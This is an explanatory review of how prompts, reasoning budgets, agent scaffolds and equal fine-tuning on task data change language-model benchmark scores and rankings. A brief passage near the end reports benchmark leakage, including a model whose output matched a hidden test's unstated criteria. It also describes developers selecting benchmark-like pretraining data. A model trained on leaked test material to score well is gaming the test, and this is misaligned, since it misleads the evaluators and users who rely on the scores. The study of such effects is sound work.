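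### Searching for a better prompt

Prompt optimisation automates the trial and error. Aali and colleagues tried two methods, neither of which used the test questions. The first, BFRS, runs the model on training questions, keeps the ones it answers well as candidate examples, and tries random sets of up to three in the prompt. It then picks the set that does best on separate validation questions. The second, MIPROv2, also has a language model propose new instructions, and uses the results so far to decide which combination of instructions and examples to try next.

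They tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. These are the average scores of four of the models, in percent:

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 64.8 | 70.9 | 57.2 | 47.8 |
| Same instruction, DSPy's layout | 65.1 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 49.3 |
| With a request to reason step by step | 69.4 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 |
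| BFRS | 69.3 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 60.4 |

The six models gained about 6 points on average with the best prompt for each, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Most of the gain came from asking the models to reason step by step, which raised the overall average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimisers added almost nothing after that. An evaluator with little time should probably start by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

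o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained nothing from the request, presumably because it reasons anyway. On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate medical values from patient notes, it beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude was ahead by 35.3% to 34.7%. The new order is well within the margin of error, but the old 13-point gap was mostly a difference in whether the models wrote out their working.

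Optimisation can also lower scores. MIPROv2 reduced Llama's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%, perhaps because the researchers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark. Keeping the original prompt as one of the candidates is safer. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimising the prompt for each model changed the rankings and which model was the best choice. But it tested no reasoning models, and it anonymised those it tested, so its results are hard to reproduce. Both studies may overstate the effect on current flagship models, nearly all of which have a reasoning mode.

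### Reasoning mode and token budget

In reasoning mode, a model writes out its working before answering. Evaluators sometimes turn this off to save money. They also set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model can process and produce for one task. A larger budget can prevent failures where the model was making progress but ran out of tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 with unusually large budgets. When a model's working grew too long for it to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another.

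On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the token budget from the usual 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on average. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens also added about 12 points, though the researchers used only 12 problems. Extra tokens added just 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model's score had levelled off within the usual 16,000. They added equally little on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, but evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens there.

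Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from allowing the model more guesses. A run counted as correct if any of its submissions was right, and in half the runs the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. Repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. In practice, users could get the same benefit only when answers are easy to check, as when a programmer has software tests that catch wrong ones.

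A small token budget can also understate the lead of newer models over older ones. *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute's summary of this and related in-house work, estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best current models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year looked about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

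Extra attempts bias comparisons in the opposite direction. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed token budget into ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This tended to help the older models more. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Giving two models the same total number of tokens is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. The evaluator also has to say how the models could use them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a minimum.

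### Tools and agent software

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses again. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, controls what the model sees and determines when the loop ends. Tools can make up for weaknesses that the test isn't meant to measure. For example, a model that makes arithmetic mistakes can write a short program to do the calculation. A better scaffold can help a model recover from a failed command or keep track of a long task.

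How much this adds is uncertain. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, started with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. The model solved 30% of a varied set of tasks in a very simple agent. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so elaborate software can lower scores.

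Two years later, METR (2026) compared its general-purpose agent software with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It measured how long a task each combination of model and software could handle, then repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the tasks. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's software in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat it in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR also read the transcripts where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than its own software, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs before making the comparison.

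Yet *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Perhaps the standard scaffold was weaker than METR's, or Claude Code is better suited to that benchmark's software repairs than to METR's mixture of tasks. Either way, a gain from agent software on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

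*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three kinds of agent software on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. On the harder tasks, the choice of software changed accuracy by 28 points for Opus 4.7, by less for the weaker Claude models, and by only 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Claude results contradict the paper's preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on the software. The 28-point figure needs some caution because it excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simplest agent also had a different web tool from the other two, and all the models ran with reasoning off.

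Other results conflict. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which better software helped stronger models less on well-defined software repairs but more on open-ended work. It also cites a survey of 66 combinations of model and software in which the models' ranking reversed from one piece of software to another. Evaluators seem to have no general way to correct for the software's effect.

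Sometimes the software mainly affects how many tokens a model uses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models with three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. The confidence intervals for all but the largest difference in success rate included zero. But *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If the evaluator had set a tight token budget, this difference could have led to a large difference in scores.

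### One prompt for all models or the best for each

A fixed prompt takes little effort to use, is easy to reproduce, and stops evaluators from favouring one model by working harder on it. Its weakness is that some models will have trained on very similar prompts. With one fixed prompt, GPT-4o led Llama on GPQA, but the lead disappeared when the layout changed, though nobody has established that training on similar prompts was the cause. Vats and Golev consider a comparison between models valid when the agent harness is fixed, but a fixed harness can also suit one model better than another.

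Choosing the best prompt for each model avoids this but favors models whose prompts received more effort. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others with their defaults was enough to change the leaderboard rankings. A developer could do this without intending to cheat, by reporting results from the prompt that worked best for its own model.

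Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose $k$ prompts are equally good for a model, whose true score is $S$, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the highest measured score is

$$E[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)] = S + m_k\sigma,$$

where $m_k$ is about 1.16 for 5 prompts and 2.25 for 50. With 1,000 questions, $\sigma$ is typically about 1.5 points. Trying 5 prompts then adds about 1.7 points and trying 50 adds about 3.4, though none of the prompts is better than the others. In practice, the prompts share the same questions and therefore some of the same error, so the bias is smaller. Choosing the prompt on separate questions removes it. Aali and colleagues did this inside each optimiser, but their "best prompt" for each model is the highest of five test scores, which makes their reported gains slightly too large.

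Testing on separate questions doesn't remove the advantage a model gains from extra effort. METR admits that in 2024 it worked mainly on its GPT-4 agents and then transferred the methods to GPT-3.5, which might have done better with as much attention. A reasonable compromise is to give every model the same optimiser, number of trials and practice questions. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) optimises prompts for each model but also runs a baseline prompt and records the gain. With both scores, a reader can see whether a model won because it did well from the start or because it responded well to optimisation. The choice of prompt hardly matters if both rankings agree, but otherwise an evaluator who announces a winner should say which kind of prompt the result depends on.

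### What published evaluations disclose

Readers usually can't find out how the evaluator ran the test, though all this assumes they can. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, using a language model to extract information from their abstracts and from the full text of about a quarter of them. Of 524 papers examined in full that covered models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied.

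The audit estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole instead of the particular models tested. This figure comes from correcting the language model's labels against 231 abstracts that two people had also labelled. Using only one person's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose labels were used, so the estimate is only precise enough to say "about half".

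The audit reran no evaluations, so it can't show that any paper's conclusion was wrong or that a better set-up would have changed it. A paper may have tested a model with reasoning turned on without mentioning it, or described a prompt that was bad. Medicine and education were overrepresented among the papers with full text. The audit's prediction was that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available, but the difference was not significant. The audit therefore gives little support to the suspicion that pessimistic results come mainly from outdated models.

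The audit proposes a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items in four groups:

| Group | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the evaluation |
| Scope and comparison | Why they chose this model from its family; whether the claim concerns the best available AI, deployed systems or this class of model; what they compared it with |
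| Configuration | Whether reasoning was on; how much reasoning; tools; agent software; prompting |
| Results | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

The proposed minimum for reporting is the exact model version, the scope of the claim and, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. Under the proposal, journals would reject papers without these before sending them to review, although a companion document still names a different minimum, the version and the evaluation date. Neither minimum is enough for comparing scores across papers, because two papers could meet either one while using different prompts, tools and agent software. To compare scores, readers need the whole configuration group, the total token budget and the rules on repeated submissions.

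### When prompting is too weak

METR's 2024 study also tested the GPT-4 base model, using a prompt that included a demonstration of how an agent should behave. The base model solved 5% of the tasks, while the version that OpenAI had trained further solved 30% in the same simple agent. METR had spent only a day or two on the prompt, and the extra training may have taught new skills as well as bringing out existing ones. Still, an evaluator who had tried only prompting would have badly underestimated what could be built from the base model.

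The clearest sign that a model needs training is that it still fails at the answer format after the evaluator has added good examples. For example, Falcon-7B could answer most ARC-Easy questions correctly, but scored at chance when it had to answer by letter, even with five worked examples. Adding another example was unlikely to help. Training is also the better choice when some of the models being compared have already been trained extensively on the task.

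If prompting barely changes a model's score, that alone is not enough reason to train the model. In Aali and colleagues' study, prompts made little difference on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, where most of the models already scored between 85% and 91%. Prompts also made little difference for most models on Medec, which tests whether models can find errors in clinical notes. The researchers suspect that the models lacked the medical knowledge for this task, in which case further training might raise their scores only by teaching them that knowledge.

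Evaluators may be able to train a commercial model through the developer's fine-tuning service. METR had only this kind of access to GPT-4, and thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially better results. If a developer offers no such service, the evaluator can't train all the models equally, and should describe the result as a comparison under the stated prompts, tools and token budgets.

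## Fine-tuning every model on the same task data

When prompting doesn't prepare models well enough for a task, an evaluator can train them all on the same task data before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did this with 56 models, and the newer models' large lead over older ones almost disappeared.

### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses training data that match the task but contain none of the test questions. For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used an auxiliary training set that comes with the benchmark. It has about 100,000 examples (30 million tokens) and consists of the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they combined two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, which together have about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens).

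Wang and Heckel object that MMLU's auxiliary set is mostly reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge. This matters less if an evaluator wants to remove differences in familiarity, because reading questions can teach a model to answer by letter without teaching it many of the facts that MMLU tests.

Reasoning benchmarks are harder to match with training data. AIME, a mathematics competition, has no official training set, so the evaluator has to find data elsewhere. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source. A score after fine-tuning therefore means little unless the evaluator names the data. Wang and Heckel didn't repeat the experiment with other models, so it doesn't show whether a different source would have changed a ranking.

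Next, the evaluator fixes the number of training examples and epochs (passes through the data). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used three epochs. Zhang and colleagues used five, with at most 50,000 examples, and considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. They used validation questions to choose between training runs, and where a benchmark had none, they set aside 20% of its training data.

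The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, should not be the same for every model. If it is too high, training can damage skills the model already has, and if it is too low, the model learns little from the examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for models under 10 billion parameters and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for larger ones. But the Qwen 2 models and four others, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse after fine-tuning, so the researchers used the lower rate for these too. The original rate would have made several of the newer models look worse than they were.

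Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each model on each benchmark and kept the version that did best on the validation questions. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), which compares models that represent text instead of generating it, reports runs at six learning rates for every pair of model and dataset. Each was repeated with five random seeds because fine-tuning such models can give quite different results from one run to the next.

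A fair comparison also requires equal effort in tuning each model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares model designs by pretraining them from scratch, recommends tuning every model in a comparison, not just the new one. Its ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained with tuned learning rates, scored 2.5 points above a comparable Nvidia model trained on the same data with the same budget. A new design that beat the Nvidia model by 2 points would have looked like an advance, even though it scored below the tuned Llama.

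Training should continue until the gains level off, because a model that began with little practice may otherwise still be catching up when the evaluator stops. The simplest check is to save the model at several points during training and plot its validation score against the number of examples. The evaluator should also check that the training helped before trusting the results. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve. That was sensible, but it limits their results to benchmarks on which fine-tuning works.

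Finally, the evaluator tests all the models with the same questions and scoring rule, and reports their scores from before the training too.

### Fifty-six models before and after

The 56 base models in the study date from 2021 to mid-2024 and have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They are all old by now, so their scores matter mainly as history. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included only models whose developers had disclosed the number of training tokens, because they needed it to estimate pretraining compute. They used a standard approximation,

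$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then began to mention practices that may amount to training on the test task. To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted the regression

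$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- $C$ is its pretraining compute.
- $c_e$ is the point of emergence, the level of $\log C$ at which models start to do better than guessing. The max makes the first term zero below that point.
- $\alpha$ is the slope above that point, or how much accuracy rises with each unit of $\log C$.
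- $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

If an older and a newer model used the same compute, every term except $\theta N$ and the noise is the same for both, so the expected difference in their scores is $\theta$. The regression makes the simplifying assumption that this advantage is the same at every scale. Models from one family share much of their training data and aren't independent evidence, so the researchers treated each family as a cluster when calculating statistical significance.

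Before the fine-tuning, $\theta$ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, both significant. Afterwards it was about half a point in size on each benchmark and not significant, with the newer models very slightly behind on MMLU. Many of the older models had risen from chance to well above it, while the newer ones gained little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained extensively on such tasks.

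The exact date of the split hardly matters. With a cutoff in September 2023 or January 2024, the newer models' lead was 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 to 16 on GSM8K, and at most 1.4 after fine-tuning. The researchers also compared other groups:

| Groups compared at equal compute | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
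| Newer and older instruction-tuned or chat models (36 models) | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Base models trained on English and Chinese, and mainly on English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |

The table gives the size of each difference in points, but ignores its direction after fine-tuning. The language comparison is a useful check because it groups the models differently. For example, Baichuan and InternLM's first models are older and were trained on both languages, while Llama 3 and Gemma are newer and were trained mainly on English. More task practice is a more plausible explanation for the bilingual group's 12-point advantage on English word problems than training on Chinese text, and the difference nearly vanishes when all the models are fine-tuned on the same task data.

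To check whether the training settings happened to suit the older models, the researchers tried five learning rates, from $6 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6 \times 10^{-5}$, on the multiple-choice data. They gave each newer model the rate that produced its highest MMLU score and left the older models on their original rates. Even with this unfair advantage, the newer models went only from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead. The check covers only MMLU, and the researchers lacked the resources to vary other settings as thoroughly.

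### Creating the lead on purpose

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the before-and-after comparison alone can't show that task practice caused the lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the lead using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of these models on the task data for one epoch to make a treated group, and kept the originals as a control group. They treated only models with at least $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs of pretraining, the compute of the smallest newer model.

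The treated copies led the control group by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. This was slightly more than the newer models' lead, which makes sense because every treated copy had trained on task data, whereas some of the newer models may not have. After the researchers gave both groups the full fine-tuning, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark and was no longer significant. The researchers knew that the groups had differed only in the extra training on task data, and the full fine-tuning removed its effect.

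They also checked whether the fine-tuned older models resembled the newer ones in more than their average score. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model was older or newer from its compute and accuracy. On GSM8K, it distinguished newer models from unmodified older ones 73.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. After the older models had trained on 64,000 examples, its accuracy fell to 52.5%. On MMLU, it fell from 64.6% to 52.2%. The classifier found no obvious difference after fine-tuning, though with so few models it might have missed a subtle one.

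The change of question format described earlier supports the same explanation.

### What happens to rankings and to progress

The group averages don't show how much an individual model's rank can change. On GSM8K, a model's rank among the 56 changed by 7.7 places on average and by 21 at most. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Some of these changes must be noise, especially between models with nearly equal scores, but 21 places is more than a third of the list.

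Fine-tuning also changed how whole model families compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better for its compute than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance, so larger Pythia models seemed no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, all three families followed about the same trend of accuracy against compute. The families probably differ a lot in prior practice, since Qwen 1.5's developers included instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's data contained little that resembles a test. Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune would have learned very little from the original scores.

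The researchers next asked how much better developers had become at turning compute into performance. For each amount of compute, they found the highest accuracy any model had reached with that amount or less. They drew a line through these points, called the Pareto frontier, once for the older models and once for all 56. They used the area between the two lines as an index of progress since November 2023.

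Fine-tuning reduced the area sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and a little over fivefold on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.08. Most of the apparent progress per unit of compute over that period therefore came from better preparation for these kinds of tests.

Newer models can still have a practical advantage. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run and fine-tune. Pretraining the two took similar amounts of compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. An index of accuracy per unit of *pretraining* compute therefore doesn't reflect the savings from the smaller size.

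We also can't infer from the study how much of the progress since 2024 comes from preparation. Developers have since put much more effort into reasoning and agent training, and models now do work that none of the 56 in the study could have done with any amount of multiple-choice practice.

### The causal argument

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out what would have to be true for task practice to be the cause. Let $T$ be the amount of training on the test task that a model has had. In their causal model, recency $N$ affects compute $C$, task practice $T$ and accuracy $A$. Compute affects both practice and accuracy, since a larger pretraining dataset may contain more test-like material. Practice affects accuracy. Written as equations, with slightly simplified notation,

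$$T = f(C) + \varphi N + \delta,$$
$$A = g(C) + \psi N + \gamma T + \eta + \varepsilon.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how practice and accuracy depend on $\log C$, with slopes that can change at $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs. The coefficient $\varphi$ is the extra practice that newer models have had, $\gamma$ is the effect of practice on accuracy, and $\psi$ is any advantage of newer models that does not come from practice or compute. The constant is $\eta$, and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The question is whether the newer models' lead comes from $\psi$ or from the product $\gamma\varphi$.

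Nobody can observe $T$, because developers rarely disclose their data and no one agrees on how to measure practice. But an evaluator can change it. Suppose fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of practice, $t$. Accuracy is then

$$A_t = g(C) + \psi N + \gamma t + \eta + \varepsilon'.$$

The term $\gamma t$ is now the same for everyone, so any difference that remains between newer and older models at equal compute is $\psi$. Subtracting this equation from the one for accuracy before fine-tuning cancels $\psi N$ and leaves

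$$A - A_t = \gamma f(C) + \gamma\varphi N - \gamma t + \text{noise},$$

in which the coefficient of $N$ is $\gamma\varphi$, the part of the lead that came through practice.

The researchers estimated $\gamma\varphi$ at 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 1.8 and 3.2. They estimated $\psi$ at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The MMLU estimate of $\psi$ is fairly precise, but the 95% confidence interval on GSM8K runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the newer models could still have had a modest real advantage or disadvantage in mathematics.

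All this assumes that fine-tuning brings every model to the same $t$, but it only adds the same number of examples to each. If an older model has seen 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a newer one 200,000, fine-tuning on another 100,000 brings them to 101,000 and 300,000. They are then equally prepared only if the effect of practice saturates, so that questions beyond the first 100,000 or so make almost no difference. The equations are linear in $T$, so they make sense only if $T$ stands for effective preparation, which eventually stops rising, rather than the number of examples seen.

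The researchers' main result, that the older models caught up, is also their evidence that fine-tuning had saturated. This is less circular than it sounds, because too little fine-tuning would usually leave the newer models with some of their lead and make them look better than they are. It therefore can't easily explain why the lead vanished. It could do so only if the older models were better in some other way that happened to cancel the remaining difference.

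A more serious possibility is that the fine-tuning taught the models so much that it hid real differences between them. It did not make all the models equal, because those with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and compute explained more of the variation in scores than before. A later section covers whether the 600,000 mathematics problems also taught the older models some mathematics.

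The argument also assumes that training on task data after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing such data into pretraining. This assumption has some support, because the classifier failed to distinguish fine-tuned older models from newer ones.

### When the practice doesn't quite match the test

The training data can differ a good deal from the test. Fine-tuning on the reading-heavy multiple-choice set, for example, also removed the newer models' lead on the lettered ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag questions discussed earlier. A further experiment showed that the data do have to match the form of the task.

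In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts a leaderboard for open models, replaced its benchmarks with harder ones, partly because it suspected contamination of the old ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same models on five of the new benchmarks without collecting new training data. They used the models that had practised mathematics for MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, and those that had practised multiple choice for the rest. These are the newer models' leads at equal compute, in points:

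| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The newer models' leads on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR look small partly because the tests were hard and all the scores were close together. Relative to the gap between the best and worst models, these leads were about as large as the lead on MMLU. Hugging Face had considered GPQA and MuSR unlikely to be contaminated, since access to GPQA's questions was restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both, and the lead disappeared after all the models were fine-tuned on the same task data. So keeping test questions secret doesn't ensure that models are equally prepared for a test.

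Newer models still had significant leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 after fine-tuning. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, but the practice questions mostly had four, so the models had hardly practised answering with E, F or G. When the researchers cut each question to four options by randomly removing six wrong ones, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They suspect that notation caused the lead on MATH Level 5, because its problems contain far more typeset equations than the practice data. They didn't test this, and the newer models may also have been better at hard mathematics. If a lead survives fine-tuning, the evaluator should try better-matched data before calling it a difference in skill.

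### Why sudden abilities become gradual

Researchers call an ability emergent when models score at chance up to some scale and suddenly do better beyond it. Such abilities are hard to predict because the scores of smaller models show no sign of the later improvement. MMLU and GSM8K were standard examples of benchmarks where this happened.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models and tested them at several points along the way. The more examples the models had practised on, the less pretraining compute they needed to beat chance on MMLU:

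| Task examples | Compute at which MMLU scores rise above chance (FLOPs) | Fit of a straight line, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. The last column gives $R^2$, the share of variation in accuracy that a straight line against $\log C$ explains. With no practice, the scores are flat and then bend upward, so a line fits badly. After 64,000 examples, a line explains almost all the variation, and an evaluator could have extrapolated from small models to large ones. GSM8K needed more practice and improved less. Its threshold fell from $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs after 320,000 examples, and $R^2$ rose from 0.52 to 0.86.

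Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier attributed sudden jumps in performance to the scoring. Accuracy gives no credit for nearly correct answers, so steady improvement can look like a jump. They recommended measures such as the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gave to each answer. But on MMLU the jump remains with the Brier score. This is probably because, when a model can't use answer letters, the probability it gives each letter barely depends on the question, and a finer measure can't detect knowledge that doesn't affect those probabilities. Cloze scoring also gives a smoother curve.

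Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same shift independently and tried to use it for forecasting. They worked with checkpoints saved while OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters were training. Instead of compute, they measured each checkpoint's scale by its pretraining loss $L$, which is lower for models that predict text better. They modelled performance as

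$$\text{Perf} = a \max(E(D) - L, 0) + b, \qquad E(D) = k (\log D)^{p} + c,$$

where $b$ is the score at chance, $a$ is the slope and $E(D)$ is the loss at which a model starts to beat chance after fine-tuning on $D$ examples. The constants $k$, $p$ and $c$ describe how that point moves as $D$ grows. They fitted the curve to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and then set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts when a larger model will beat chance without any fine-tuning.

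On all four benchmarks they tried, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point. When they left out the later checkpoints, they could still predict it with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, but they needed about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test. The forecasts can be fragile. Without the three smallest sets of fine-tuning data, the error on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to nearly 1 nat. They also forecast that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to beat chance on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, but could not check this.

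In smaller experiments on MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning, even in its most restricted form. Prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of inputs placed before the prompt, didn't move it, and neither did using five worked examples instead of none. For weak models, changing the weights seems to matter, and training a small add-on may be enough. Snell and colleagues also point out that always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6% on GSM8K, so a model that rises from zero to 2% after fine-tuning may have learned no mathematics.

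The two studies differ somewhat on what an early threshold means. A second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on different data, beat chance on MMLU earlier than the first, and Snell and colleagues take this as a sign of better data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that supposedly better pretraining data may just contain more material resembling the tests. Developers can select such material deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, training a classifier to recognise the top tenth, and keeping the tenth of the data that it scores highest. Data chosen this way might be better in general, but an early rise on the same benchmarks is poor evidence of that. A better test would be to give models from both datasets the same fine-tuning before comparing them.

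Neither study establishes why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Snell and colleagues ask whether it brings out a hidden skill or helps the model learn a new one faster.

### Costs, incentives and newer models

Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, while all the testing took about 400. The largest models needed two eight-chip machines each. The compute required also grows with the number of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks at three learning rates, so they needed 4,392 training runs to get the 1,464 models they tested. They limited the compute by using models of at most 14 billion parameters and a method that trains only a small share of the weights. They suspect that this method sometimes left models incompletely adapted.

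Evaluators may also lack suitable training data. Zhang and colleagues note that many recent benchmarks come without any, and they urge benchmark designers to supply some. Even supplying it won't help if a developer has trained on a large private collection of similar tasks that nobody else can match.

Equal fine-tuning might also discourage developers from preparing specially for a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game in which a designer picks the testing rules and developers then decide how much effort to put into raising their scores. Under the usual rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing its effort alone. If the designer fine-tunes every model before testing, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof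 assumes a simplified game in which each model has a single underlying quality, so it gives a reason to try the rule but doesn't predict what companies would do.

Contamination is a growing problem for this method. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that test sets have entered the pretraining data of recent base models. It also tested models after further training, and the output of one, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, included all four vocal ranges that a hidden test on musical harmony would check, though the task's instructions didn't mention them. The 56-model study could treat familiarity with the task as the main difference between generations, but an evaluator comparing models from late 2026 can't assume this. Fine-tuning every model on the same data doesn't remove memorised answers, so the final test should use questions written after the models were trained.

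## Whether equal fine-tuning makes rankings agree

In the 56-model study, equal fine-tuning almost removed the newer models' lead. Someone choosing a model also needs to know whether a ranking on one benchmark will hold on another, or on a private task. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings on different benchmarks agree much more once every model has had the same fine-tuning, but most of that agreement comes from comparisons between models of different sizes.

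### Sixty-one models and 24 benchmarks

The study covered 37 base models and 24 instruction-tuned ones from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families. They range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and all came out before 2025.

Nine of the benchmarks test language understanding, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Five test question answering, four test common sense, and two each test science, mathematics and medicine. On 22 of the 24, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. On the other two, GSM8K and a set of factual questions called NQ-Open, the model writes an answer.

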